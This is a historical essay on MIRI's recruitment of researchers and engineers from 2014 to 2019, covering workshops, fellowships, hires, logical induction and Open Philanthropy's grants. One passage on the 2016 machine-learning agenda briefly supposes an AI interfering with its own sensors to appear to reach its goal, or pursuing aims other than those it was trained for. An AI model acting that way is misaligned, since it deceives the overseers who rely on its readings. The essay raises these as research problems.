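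In May 2014 MIRI (2014) offered to fund mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers anywhere who organised their own workshops. A workshop could be as simple as a few friends reading MIRI papers together, scribbling on whiteboards and going out to dinner, or participants could spend several days on one approach to one problem. MIRI would sometimes send a researcher to the opening meeting or arrange a video call. MIRI said it wanted to get more people thinking about AI safety and to find researchers to invite to its main workshops and to hire.

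Sam Eisenstat organised a meeting of this kind at the University of Waterloo in Canada on 7 February 2015. *MIRIxUW workshop report* (Eisenstat, 2015) describes four people discussing three texts on how to give probabilities to mathematical statements. They spent most of the day reading one of these, a paper by Christiano, and working out why it used its particular measure of distance. One member noticed a resemblance to quantum logic. Eisenstat explained why methods closely related to one of Fallenstein's were "dogmatic", meaning roughly that they rule out some statements they cannot disprove, and conjectured that Fallenstein's method had the same fault. He concluded that the group mainly needed to learn first-order logic, and offered to lecture on it.

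Three months later, in May 2015, Eisenstat attended a MIRI workshop in Berkeley. Garrabrant proposed a conjecture there about how the length of a proof might be used to define what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. Garrabrant then revised it, and Eisenstat showed that both versions were false. Garrabrant worked for MIRI as a paid associate that year and joined full time in December. Eisenstat was on the staff by November 2017.

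Malo Bourgon (2016), in *2015 in review*, counted 36 MIRIx events that MIRI sponsored in a year. A day's reading by four people cost very little, and the organiser did the first round of selection before MIRI spent any time on it. However, MIRI could learn from a small group in Waterloo only that its members were keen and could follow the papers. It had to see them at its own workshops to learn whether they could contribute. MIRI discontinued the scheme as of 2024, when it listed fifteen groups, from Vancouver to Kagoshima.

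### Counting the participants

MIRI kept changing the format after 2013. In May 2014 it invited only people who had attended before, which Muehlhauser said meant nobody would have to bring newcomers up to speed. In the summer of 2015 it held six three-day introductory workshops, each on a single topic from its research agenda. The series on logic, probability and reflection, which had begun in November 2012, held its eighth workshop in August 2016 and its ninth and last that November. Thirteen people attended the ninth, most of whom had been to earlier workshops. Six were already on MIRI's staff, and three of the other seven (Eisenstat, Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen) joined within a year. MIRI also ran four workshops in 2016 and 2017 for people with a background in machine learning.

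The number of participants MIRI eventually hired can be estimated from the published lists. The table leaves out Yudkowsky and anyone already on staff, and counts each person once, at their earliest appearance from April 2013 on. "Staff" means that MIRI announced the person as a full-time researcher or gave MIRI as their affiliation in a later list.

| Workshops | New participants | Later on MIRI's staff |
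|---|---|---|
| April and July 2013 | 14 | 5 (Critch, Demski, Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Taylor) |
| September to December 2013 | 20 | 1 (Soares) |
| Six introductory workshops, 2015 | 35 | 2 (Eisenstat, Garrabrant) |

For 2013 alone the ratio is six in 34, or about one in six. Over the whole table it is eight in 69. The ratio fell steeply after July 2013. MIRI had probably asked the most likely candidates first, and the later workshops that year included established academics, such as the mathematician John Baez, who had less reason to move to a small charity. The fall fits Muehlhauser's remarks that few people were suited to the work, but eight hires are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

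The ratio also depends on when it is measured. LaVictoire joined in March 2015, Jessica Taylor in August and Andrew Critch in September, about two years or more after the April 2013 workshop that all three attended. Demski attended in July 2013 and still gave another affiliation in November 2016. At the end of 2014, the ratio for the 2013 group would have been two in 34.

Repeat invitations were a weaker sign that someone would join MIRI than its method might suggest. Thirteen of the 34 attendees came to more than one workshop in 2013, and three of them later joined. Three of the 21 who came once also joined. Fallenstein is the clearest case of someone who went through every step in order.

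All six of the full-time researchers MIRI hired for its mathematical work in 2014 and 2015 had attended a workshop before they joined, so the workshops were the route into these jobs. The workshops may not have found all six, because MIRI already knew some participants beforehand. Nobody compared the workshops with another way of choosing researchers. The lists do not record who declined an offer or show how good the rejected candidates would have been. Mihály Bárász of Google, who was at the original workshop in 2012, received an offer in 2015 and planned to join later, but he does not appear as staff in any list after that.

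A count of hires also leaves out what the workshops did for people who worked elsewhere. Jan Leike came to the Oxford workshop in 2013 as a student at Freiburg. He later solved a long-standing problem in game theory using a tool that Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had developed, and published the solution with Taylor and Fallenstein while at the Australian National University. He never joined MIRI's staff, but he was a success by its second aim.

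### The summer fellows and interns

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP) was a longer trial with more teaching. CFAR ran the first session for MIRI over three weeks in July 2015, for people who wanted to do technical research on the alignment of superintelligent systems. When a reader complained that most good candidates would already have summer plans, the organisers admitted that the programme was a last-minute idea and said they had thought of waiting a year. They would go ahead only if they could find at least fourteen good participants. The programme was free, and applicants had an interview. The organisers looked for mathematical ability and knowledge but set no formal prerequisites.

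They gave two reasons for not waiting. First, AI risk had become a respectable subject faster than they expected, and many people in what they called the high-math community were interested and had applied. Second, running a programme for MIRI had become easier to reconcile with CFAR's public image as an organisation for everybody who wanted to think better.

The first session produced one full-time and two part-time researchers for MIRI, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016). It had at least fourteen participants, so at most about one in five became MIRI researchers. MIRI did not name the three, but the full-time one was very probably Garrabrant, since Bourgon reported that the summer's events had led directly to offers to Garrabrant and Bárász. If so, he is counted as a recruit from both the workshops and the fellowship, and we cannot tell which led to his hiring.

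The 2016 session lasted sixteen days in June and had fourteen participants, from undergraduates to startup founders and assistant professors. It began with a four-day CFAR retreat on reasoning skills. After a day off, participants took a two-day course on MIRI's research agenda and did three days of joint research, much like one of MIRI's own workshops. After another day off, they spent the last three days practicing forecasting, talking individually with MIRI researchers, discussing how to think about security, and planning further work. MIRI said that finding future staff had been useful, but that the main purpose was to develop participants' skills and give them a crash course in MIRI's research.

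MIRI had just held a very different event, a 22-day colloquium with the Future of Humanity Institute for established AI researchers. More than fifty people from 25 institutions attended, though only about fifteen were present on a typical day. Participants told MIRI they wanted more structure, and MIRI decided to make such events shorter and more focused. The colloquium started collaborations with academics but did little to test candidates, since they could come and go as they pleased.

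Competition for the fellowship grew. In 2017 about fifty people applied for twenty places. In 2018, when the organisers called it the AI Summer Fellows Program, they received more than 170 applications for thirty places. MIRI described the 2018 session as more mathematical than the previous one, and better both at engaging with alignment problems and at starting collaborations that continued afterwards.

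Six of that summer's participants were MIRI's own research interns, who stayed for ten weeks from June to August. Much of their work was on tiling agents, including the search for ways an agent that maximises expected value could trust a more capable successor. An internship gave MIRI about four times as long to watch someone as the fellowship did. MIRI had also taken on three interns in 2015, two of whom tidied up and consolidated its older results. Some of the 2018 interns had come through the earlier stages. Alex Appel and Alex Zhu had attended MIRI workshops, and Alex Mennen was the contact for the MIRIx group in Los Angeles.

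The fifth session ran from 9 to 24 August 2019 at CFAR's venue in Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco. Applications closed on 31 March and the organisers interviewed finalists in the first half of April, a far more orderly selection than in 2015. *MIRI Summer Fellows Program* (2019) lists four aims for participants: to notice their own biases; to ask why they believed what they did, especially about the future of AI; to learn the field's main disagreements and the arguments behind them; and to practise research with MIRI's staff. Meanwhile, a shorter series, AIRCS, was recruiting programmers.

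About half of this was training in how to think. MIRI believed that its best contributors had benefited from Yudkowsky's posts on reasoning, and that a retreat could pass on the same habits more quickly. But a recruiter who spends several days teaching people a way of thinking and then watches them do research is partly seeing how readily they took to the teaching. MIRI may well have wanted to know that, since it was looking for people whose judgement resembled its own, but this would be a poor way to find good researchers who thought about AI differently.

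The arrangement also made some of the people in it uncomfortable. A former CFAR instructor recalled that some colleagues worked there because they thought it was the best way they could help prevent catastrophe. The instructor had not joined for that reason, and had told people that the job was to help them use their own minds better. The instructor later contrasted this with workshops that took in thoughtful, driven people and produced possible AI safety researchers.

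A logician who attended AIRCS and hoped for an internship at MIRI described the candidate's side in *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, finding the workshop and the recruitment too intertwined to describe separately. The writer warned that the rejection had probably affected the account drastically, if only because someone who had got the internship would have been less free to say what happened.

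## The hires of 2014 to 2017 and how their work was judged

At the end of 2013 Yudkowsky was MIRI's only full-time researcher. Over the next four years MIRI hired eleven more. By November 2017 about eight people were doing research there, not counting the first of the programmers it had begun to hire.

| Date | Change | Full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares join | 3 |
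| March 2015 | Patrick LaVictoire joins | 4 |
| June 2015 | Soares becomes executive director | 3 |
| August 2015 | Jessica Taylor joins | 4 |
| September 2015 | Andrew Critch joins | 5 |
| December 2015 | Scott Garrabrant joins | 6 |
| September 2016 | Ryan Carey joins as assistant research fellow | 7 |
| April 2017 | Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff join | 9 |
| By July 2017 | Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski join; LaVictoire and Taylor leave | 9 |
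| By November 2017 | Critch has moved to UC Berkeley | 8 |

MIRI's own count in October 2016 was also seven. The later figures are that count plus hires and minus departures, assuming that nobody else left. The table leaves out Soares after June 2015 because MIRI regarded his new job as mainly administrative. It also leaves out associates and interns, of whom MIRI had seven in October 2016.

Most of the recruits were mathematicians, but several had worked in industry. According to MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015), LaVictoire had a doctorate in mathematics and had done applied machine learning at the search startup Quixey. Critch had been an algorithmic trader. Taylor had just finished a master's degree in computer science at Stanford. Herreshoff, who had spent five years as a software engineer at Google, joined more than four years after attending the original workshop in November 2012.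 In October 2016, MIRI was still expecting Mihály Bárász, who had a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to join.

### What held the team back

In the autumn of 2016, MIRI was aiming for 13 to 17 technical researchers, about twice as many as it had at the time.

Soares later wrote that MIRI used to require an extremely close match with its own research taste, and what he and Taylor said at the time fits that. In October 2016 MIRI (2016) answered readers' questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. Taylor said the ideal researcher could take a thorny philosophical problem and state parts of it mathematically. Soares wanted more than this. His ideal researcher had a personal view of what it would take to build an aligned AI, worked towards solving the whole problem, and could defend that view under scrutiny. He also had his own heuristics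 about which of these plans were exciting. So a candidate had to think independently about the entire subject and reach a plan that Soares found promising, which few people will do.

Writing was the other skill in short supply. Malo Bourgon said MIRI was giving priority to people who could write well and quickly, and Soares called technical writing one of the main bottlenecks. In *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares*, Soares recalled writing a dozen papers in his first year, half of them as main author. He still did much of the writing in 2016 to free up the other researchers' time, but he thought MIRI had probably spent too much of that year writing up results and could have written less and faster.

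One reader asked whether MIRI had considered hiring a senior mathematician to supervise the others. It had, but decided against it because a lack of supervision did not seem to be holding the research back, and the intuitions MIRI wanted did not seem to come with seniority.

Money also mattered, though less than the fundraising appeals suggest. In 2015 MIRI ran two fundraisers, and the summer one alone raised $629,123 from 258 donors, according to MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015). In 2016 it ran a single drive from mid-September to the end of October, with a basic target of $750,000 and higher targets for faster growth. The drive raised $589,248 from 251 donors. Gifts in November and December made up the shortfall, and income for the year was $2.29 million, up from $1.58 million in 2015.

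MIRI spent less than it had planned in both 2016 and 2017. It budgeted $1.83 million for 2016 and spent $1.73 million, because it took on fewer researchers than it expected. For 2017 it forecast $2.1–2.5 million and spent about $1.9 million. MIRI (2017) attributed this to higher turnover among researchers, which left fewer net additions than it had budgeted for. By late 2016, the difficulty of finding and keeping researchers seems to have limited MIRI more than money did.

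### The machine-learning agenda

In May 2016 MIRI (2016) announced a second research programme, led by Taylor, to work out what to do if smarter-than-human AI came fairly soon and resembled the machine learning of the day. The Agent Foundations programme did not depend on assumptions about when such AI would arrive or how it would be built. Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch, half the team, were to spend most of their time on the new programme for at least a year.

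Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, set out eight problems. The May announcement illustrates them with examples that are much more concrete than MIRI's usual ones:

- Suppose every photograph of a tank in a classifier's training data has a cloudy sky, and every photograph without one is sunny. The data do not settle how to classify a tank in sunshine. How can the system detect this and ask a person?
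- A system that learns from a hundred burritos might find that very small ones are cheapest to make and still count. How can it make ordinary burritos and stay away from the edge of the concept?
- An AI with the goal of putting a strawberry in the room might achieve the same reading by interfering with its own sensors. How can designers specify a goal about the room itself?
- A person judging a program's stories would like to know whether it plagiarised them. How can designers train it to supply, with each story, a report that helps the person judge?

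The remaining problems include limiting side effects and getting a system not to try too hard. Taylor's group had in mind an AI that carries out limited tasks on instruction rather than one that tries to improve the world at large. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) places the agenda between Agent Foundations and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a proposal from the same summer led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google Brain. *Concrete Problems* concentrated on experiments with existing systems.

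A forum reader asked why an organisation that looked for neglected problems was moving into machine learning, of all fields. Taylor answered that hardly anyone was studying these particular problems. If powerful AI came soon, there would be less time for safety research, so work aimed at that case was especially scarce. Taylor also found it hard to think about alignment without considering how one might train a system through feedback. In the announcement, Taylor had also said that working on machine learning would make it easier to collaborate with AI researchers.

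With the agenda, MIRI also made its first real attempt to hire a different kind of researcher. Demski and Bárász had already accepted posts and were meant to work on Agent Foundations, and Bourgon hoped the next couple of hires would be on the machine-learning side. Carey, a data scientist who had been collaborating on the agenda, joined that September.

MIRI (2017) announced the next hires, Eisenstat and Herreshoff, in March 2017. Both came from Google and knew some machine learning (Eisenstat had worked there on building deep learning models automatically), but MIRI listed their research interests as the foundations of reasoning, uncertainty about mathematics and agents that reason about themselves. By July LaVictoire and Taylor had left, and by November a workshop list showed Critch at UC Berkeley. Everyone who was due to spend at least a year on the programme had left within eighteen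 months of its announcement.

The research had also gone slowly. Soares scored progress in each area from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"), and most of the agenda fell under two of his headings, error tolerance and value specification. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), he had expected both to score 3 in 2016, but gave them a 1 and a 2. For 2017 he forecast a 1 in both. By spring 2017 Taylor was working with Eisenstat and Garrabrant on a question closer to Agent Foundations. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reports that research priorities had "shifted somewhat", reflecting the arrivals and departures, and in December MIRI listed most of the agenda's problems under a heading within Agent Foundations. The programme seems to have depended on the three people who started it, and with one assistant as its only new recruit, it had nobody to carry it on.

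### Logical induction

The team's best-known result came that same year from the older agenda. It concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

Ordinary probability theory can't represent this kind of doubt, because it requires a reasoner who is certain of some axioms to be certain of everything that follows from them. A reasoner with limited time can't know all of these consequences. For example, a long enough calculation would settle whether the digit of π in decimal place 10¹⁰⁰ is a 7, but no computer could finish it. The sensible probability that it is a 7 is one in ten, since nobody has found a pattern in the digits of π that would make any digit more likely there.

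According to Bourgon, Garrabrant thought of the solution while walking to work. He wrote it up with Soares, Taylor, Benson-Tilsen and Critch as *Logical Induction*. The solution works like a market. Each statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement turns out true and nothing if it turns out false, and the share's price is the probability assigned to the statement. The prices must be set so that no fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

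If the market kept charging thirty cents for "this digit is a 7" at one remote decimal place after another, a program that sold the share every time would pay out a dollar in only about one case in ten, and its profits would grow without limit. The price must therefore approach ten cents. Similarly, if the ten shares for a single place, one for each possible digit, cost $1.20 together, a program could sell all ten for a certain gain of twenty cents, because exactly one of them will pay, and then do the same at the next place. Prices must also come to respect the logical relations between statements, and they do this before anyone has proved or disproved the statements, so MIRI described the method as outpacing deduction. The guarantees hold only in the long run, and the calculation is far too slow to be practical.

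Benson-Tilsen saw a connection with the Löbian obstacle. Löb's theorem prevents a system from trusting its own proofs in general, but a reasoner of this new kind can believe that if it will later be confident of a statement, the statement is probably true. This self-trust is weaker than the kind Löb's theorem rules out, and it causes no contradiction.

Soares had said in 2015 that serious progress on any one of five open problems within five years would thrill him. He thought logical induction made serious progress on two of them and perhaps three. He wrote that he would have lost confidence in MIRI's approach if nothing of this calibre had appeared in that time.

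### Open Philanthropy's review

While MIRI was writing up logical induction, Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to pay for a bigger team. It reviewed five results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked for the selection to favour work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional hire was likely to contribute.

Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, took part. Steinhardt and Amodei had argued with Yudkowsky about MIRI's strategy in 2013. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, spent about a hundred hours trying to understand the agenda. Logical induction got less scrutiny than the rest because MIRI had asked for confidentiality and had not yet written it up. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed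 it, after seeing a presentation.

The reviewers mostly found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar of Cambridge on a theorem-proving program that reasons about itself. One reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. The combined output seemed about what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. This bears on MIRI's decision not to hire a senior mathematician, although MIRI would have answered that no available supervisor understood the problems.

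The advisers also doubted that the problems mattered much for safety. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The leading AI systems of the following decade did come from deep learning, so that was a reasonable scenario to worry about. But Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, was the most optimistic of the four about MIRI.

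Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. It was unsure of its assessment because few people were qualified to make one. It expected MIRI to draw more technical people into the field, hoped the machine-learning agenda would turn out better, and wanted to recognise MIRI's early work describing the alignment problem. Part of the grant was also meant to acknowledge the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. MIRI fell far short of its hiring plans in 2016 and 2017, so it is doubtful that the larger sum would have brought in all those researchers.

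Soares agreed that two of the papers were easy results "once you're looking for them", and the proof in one had taken less than a week. He was impressed that Garrabrant had worked out what to look for. Each paper captured one of the abilities that logical induction later combined, and seeing why the two were hard to combine had been a key to the discovery. Soares had told Open Philanthropy beforehand that he saw only an 8 per cent chance that outside reviewers would find one of the papers good, and a 20 per cent chance for the other. He blamed himself for explaining the research badly to Dewey, and he was surprised at how far apart their views were.

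A forum reader named Gregory was not persuaded, and thought it was a strange mistake to submit weak papers to a review of technical quality. He could hardly imagine a fairer hearing, since two of the people involved, Dewey and Christiano, had worked with MIRI before. If MIRI could not convince Dewey in a hundred hours, he thought, its appeal to misunderstanding made it look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". Soares replied that MIRI had published only ten relevant papers in the period, and that Open Philanthropy had left out a stronger one because it did not fit other criteria.

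MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress. If that is right, the bad review is weak evidence about the quality of the work, but donors also have hardly any way to find out whether MIRI's researchers are good. Gregory bet Carl Shulman, MIRI's former strategy researcher, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment would be no better.

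### The grant of 2017 and the case for deconfusion

Gregory lost, and Shulman chose MIRI to receive the money. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) gives two main reasons for increasing its support sooner than expected. The first was a very positive review of logical induction by a researcher whom others in machine learning regarded as outstanding and who was also interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with those qualifications who was comparably excited about MIRI's research. The second was that it had by then made several more grants in AI safety, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

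Most of its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research, but it now saw a much more robust case that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, considering how different it was from other safety research. One expert's enthusiasm is fair evidence for a claim that modest. But the expert was judging a paper, and by then Taylor, who co-wrote it, had left MIRI.

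The grant was $1.25 million a year. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that this was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and that MIRI had to raise the other half elsewhere. MIRI expected to spend most of the money on salaries, including those of research engineers.

MIRI never claimed that logical induction would be useful in the way its critics wanted. In October 2016 Soares called it a step towards understanding good reasoning, "not a tool for aligning AI systems on the object level", and said it was not terribly useful in isolation. At the end of 2017 MIRI wrote that it studied gaps in the theory of reasoning and decision-making to reduce its own confusion about which kinds of AI could be aligned. In 2018 Soares called this aim deconfusion and defended logical induction by that standard.

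The reply addresses the complaint that engineers could not use the work. It is weaker against the advisers' other doubt, whether these were the confusions that needed clearing up. Soares's scores offer a partial check on progress. He set the scale and did the marking himself, but he recorded forecasts and reported results both above and below them. For 2015 he had forecast a 3 for both uncertainty about mathematics and error tolerance, and he gave the first a 5 and the second a 1.

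## Hiring software engineers from 2017 to 2019

In December 2017 MIRI announced that it wanted to hire about ten research staff in two years, most of them software engineers. It had taken four years to hire eleven researchers, four of whom had since left or moved to other work. It had planned to grow slowly to between 13 and 17 researchers and then stop. Now it hoped to pass that size quickly, and did not expect to run out of important work for skilled and motivated people. It admitted that hiring would still be hard. But until then it had looked for productive researchers who could work largely on their own, whereas a good programmer could help by building the experiments that MIRI's researchers wanted to run.

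### Why engineers became useful

Soares explained in a 2018 post for MIRI why the institute was hiring engineers. Previously, the only way it knew to speed up its research was to add what he called a "(relatively atypical) breed of mathematician". The research directions it began in 2017 involved writing software to test the researchers' intuitions and building tools to do this quickly and repeatedly. MIRI believed that excellent engineers from many backgrounds could advance this work.

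Software also gives quicker feedback than philosophy, since a programmer finds out within minutes whether the code compiles, while someone trying to define good reasoning may work for months without learning whether the approach is any good. Soares told applicants this was one of the job's attractions. He also found it easier to see what to try next in the new work than in Agent Foundations. MIRI therefore no longer required an extremely close match in research taste, although it still wanted a fairly close one.

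MIRI was also in more of a hurry and had more money. Many of its staff were somewhat alarmed by the speed of progress in machine learning. An anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum had given MIRI $1.01 million in 2017, and MIRI announced in 2018 that a second anonymous Ethereum investor had given it $1.02 million.

Soares warned that people who were not excited by logical induction probably would not be excited by the new work either. MIRI had widened the range of skills it accepted in recruits much more than the range of opinions.

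### What the engineers were to work on

Little is public about the 2017 directions, because MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its results internal. According to Soares, the directions came from separate ideas that he, Fallenstein and Yudkowsky had.

The most ambitious aim was to find new foundations for optimisation, the process by which a machine searches for whatever scores best on some measure. Modern machine learning relies on gradient descent. Engineers start with a network that contains a huge number of adjustable values and measure its error on some examples. They calculate whether raising or lowering each value would reduce the error, change all the values slightly in the helpful direction, and repeat this many times. This works for an enormous range of tasks, but nobody designs what happens inside the network, so it is hard to find out what the finished system is pursuing. Soares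 feared that it would pursue something other than what the engineers had trained it for, just as people came to want things other than spreading their genes.

MIRI hoped to find a method that people could understand and direct from the start, and that applied about as widely as gradient descent. It was not trying to match the speed or convenience of existing methods. Soares wrote that its algorithms would not be recognizing cat pictures any time soon, and he expected most outsiders to see the work as academic.

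MIRI also wanted to find parts of thinking that people could inspect completely. Early AI researchers had achieved a kind of transparency by writing out symbols and rules by hand, but MIRI did not want to return to that approach or lose touch with the less orderly processing in neural networks. It also planned experiments on alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had yet put into a simulated environment. One of the questions behind this work, Soares said, was whether there is a watertight way to limit how much optimisation happens inside an optimiser.

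MIRI wrote much of its code in Haskell, a functional programming language. A Haskell program consists largely of functions in the mathematical sense, which always give the same output for the same input. Haskell also has a strict type system. Every value has a type, such as number or text, and the compiler, which translates the code into a form the computer can run, rejects code that mixes up types.

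Some related languages have dependent types, which can refer to particular values. For instance, a programmer can declare that a function joins a list of *m* items to a list of *n* items and returns a list of *m* + *n* items, and the compiler rejects code that would lose an item. The declaration is in effect a small theorem, and code that the compiler accepts is a proof of it. Type theory is the branch of logic that studies such systems, and MIRI's researchers often used it to think about their code.

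This helps explain why an institute of logicians wanted programmers. MIRI's *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference* had already advertised a post for a functional programmer in March 2016. The recruit would begin by writing a strongly typed language inside that same language, as a step towards programs that can prove theorems about programs very like themselves. The Löbian obstacle arises in this setting. MIRI acknowledged that, because of Gödel's results, no program could reason about itself in full generality. But it hoped for methods that would work most of the time, since people trust their own reasoning in many situations. Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of the 2017 directions in about 2015, so the post probably belonged to the same line of work.

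### From machine learning to Haskell

MIRI's first general advertisement for engineers, *Software Engineer Internship / Staff Openings* (April 2017), offered paid internships of two to three months with a focus on machine learning. Interns would begin by replicating recent papers and trying variations on them, and those who did well would go on to build prototypes of alignment ideas. MIRI planned to try out many more people than it would keep. It wanted people with broad and deep programming skills, a good grasp of the basic ideas of alignment and an ability to work with little supervision. It also wanted people who would accept less than the market rate, because a charity could not match the pay at the big companies nearby.

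Within eight months MIRI had dropped the low pay and most of its interest in interns. In December 2017 it was looking for experienced engineers to work full time and was generally happy to pay excellent applicants whatever they needed. It still preferred people with machine-learning experience, although Taylor and LaVictoire, who had been leading its machine-learning research, had left by then. Its two main requirements were programming ability and value alignment, meaning that applicants shared MIRI's aims.

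The first two engineers MIRI announced were fairly similar to the people it had hired before. Jesse Liptrap had spent four years at Google, working on the database of facts behind its search results, and had a doctorate in mathematics. Nick Tarleton had been lead architect at Quixey, LaVictoire's former employer, and had attended MIRI's first summer fellowship in 2015.

By November 2018 MIRI no longer preferred engineers with a machine learning background. Soares said it wanted people who "natively think in math or code", were generally capable, and took seriously the problem of becoming less confused about alignment. He set the technical standard at the level of a high-end Google programmer. Applicants did not need a doctorate, a background in machine learning, research experience or "a 1-in-a-million test score". They had to be in Berkeley to work on the projects that MIRI found most exciting.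 Soares said that salaries were more flexible than people usually supposed, but that MIRI would be a pretty terrible deal for someone who only wanted a job.

That month MIRI (2018) announced its best-known engineering recruit, Edward Kmett, who maintained a large share of the libraries that Haskell programmers rely on. He was known mainly for popularising lenses. A Haskell program normally makes a new version of a piece of data instead of altering the original, which is awkward when the part to be changed is deep inside a larger structure. A lens combines a way to read one part of a structure with a way to copy the structure with that part changed. Programmers can join lenses together, so a lens for the address in a customer record and a lens for the postcode in an address combine into a lens for the customer's postcode.

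MIRI's arrangement with Kmett differed somewhat from what it had described. He did not move to Berkeley until 2019, and MIRI let him pursue his own long-standing aim to make programming languages both very reliable and very fast. Kmett later wrote that he worked "around the edges" of MIRI's projects, partly because some of his own work needed more feedback from outsiders than he could get working in private. He looked for obstacles he could remove for the other researchers, and helped when one of their projects came close to something he knew. His contacts among functional programmers also made him useful to MIRI as a recruiter.

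### Interviews and paid tasks

Shlegeris was most applicants' first contact. He had been an engineer at PayPal and the first employee of Triplebyte, a company that tests programmers for employers. He began recruiting for MIRI in late 2017, conducted most of the technical interviews for engineering posts, and by 2019 was splitting his time about equally between research and recruiting. People who were unsure whether to apply could write to him first, or talk to Salamon or Blake Borgeson, a new board member who helped with technical recruiting.

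*AIRCS Workshop* is the fullest public account of the next stages. It is by the rejected logician mentioned earlier, who is named in the discussion as Arthur. In February 2019 he saw that Yudkowsky had shared a message from Shlegeris urging software engineers in the effective altruism movement to apply to MIRI if they could imagine wanting to work there. Arthur was a former postdoctoral researcher who sometimes programmed and was not really a member of the movement, but he applied.

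Arthur began with a Triplebyte quiz, which he found extremely easy. He then had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher. In the first, he said he was not convinced that MIRI's work was important, and was convinced at most that its staff believed it was. He pointed out that an organisation funded by donations has a strong incentive to be persuasive. He assumed this would end his application, but the interviewer did not seem to mind. The second call covered programming and theory and included a short exercise. He got some of the answers wrong, including one about Coq, a language with dependent types.

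MIRI then gave Arthur a programming problem to solve in 14 hours over two days, and paid him for the time. Two hours' pay was more than a doctoral student in France earned in a day. Shlegeris said that paying people for trial work was good practice, and that the rate was lower than a contractor in the San Francisco area would charge. Arthur was puzzled that MIRI also invited him to a workshop before he had done the task. Shlegeris had thought Arthur would very likely do well, and he did.

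### The AIRCS workshops

MIRI and CFAR ran the first AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshop in February 2018, and held eight that year and eight the next. Soares described them as open only to people whom Shlegeris "arbitrarily deems" to be probably above MIRI's technical hiring bar. MIRI paid for everything, including travel from anywhere in the world. The workshops lasted four to five days and were held in CFAR's former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, two hours' drive from Berkeley. According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the organisers recruited largely from communities, such as functional programmers, whose ways of thinking seemed well suited to the problems.

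Salamon put attendance at about 15, compared with 23 at a one-off CFAR workshop in 2016 that also covered AI alignment, so participants had more time to talk one to one. Arthur, who remembered about 20 participants, described 70-minute sessions that each included between a quarter and a half of them. Many sessions taught CFAR's techniques for thinking, such as the double crux, in which two people who disagree look for a claim that would change both their minds if it turned out differently. There were also talks about AI. In one, Shlegeris compared the computation in brains with that in computers, used this to estimate when computers might simulate a person or the whole of evolution, and asked the participants what was wrong with the argument. Kmett was there talking about Haskell, and Arthur found that conversation between sessions was often far more technical than the sessions.

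MIRI and CFAR ran the workshops partly to introduce able people to AI risk, and were pleased when participants went on to other safety organisations. Salamon stressed this in her reply to Arthur. MIRI also wanted to get to know potential staff, and for some participants the workshop was part of a job application.

Arthur found the two purposes hard to combine. There were several sessions of circling, a group exercise in which people try to describe what they are feeling at that moment. As he understood it, he was supposed to be as honest as possible about his feelings in front of people who might hire him. Shlegeris thought this was a poor description of circling. The staff also asked participants to practise the techniques on a personal problem, and one of Arthur's biggest problems was that he needed a salary. On the last day he filled in a feedback form about what was, for him, part of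 a job interview whose result he did not yet know.

On a trip to the beach, Arthur told Shlegeris that this was awkward. Shlegeris agreed but did not see what he could do about it. Arthur suggested warning applicants beforehand, and Shlegeris later wrote that he thought he did mention it. Half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris told Arthur that MIRI did not want to go further with him for the time being.

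In his comment on the post, Shlegeris confirmed that the workshop had decided the matter. He thought Arthur was really smart and a good programmer. He had guessed beforehand that Arthur knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI straight away, but had thought the gamble worth taking. Arthur wrote that he would have liked to know this earlier. He had thought MIRI might mainly want developers who got on with people like its staff and could learn the rest after joining.

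MIRI's two requirements of December 2017 help explain this outcome. Arthur passed the quiz, the calls and the paid task, which tested programming ability, but the workshop tested how he thought about AI risk. He kept asking there why anyone should believe that the danger was close, and a staff member told him that his questions showed he did not really understand the risks. In a discussion just after the double crux session, he found that the disagreement came partly from his being far more pessimistic than most of the staff about the future of research. He did not know whether the technique had helped. He left without knowing what he would have done at MIRI if it had hired him.

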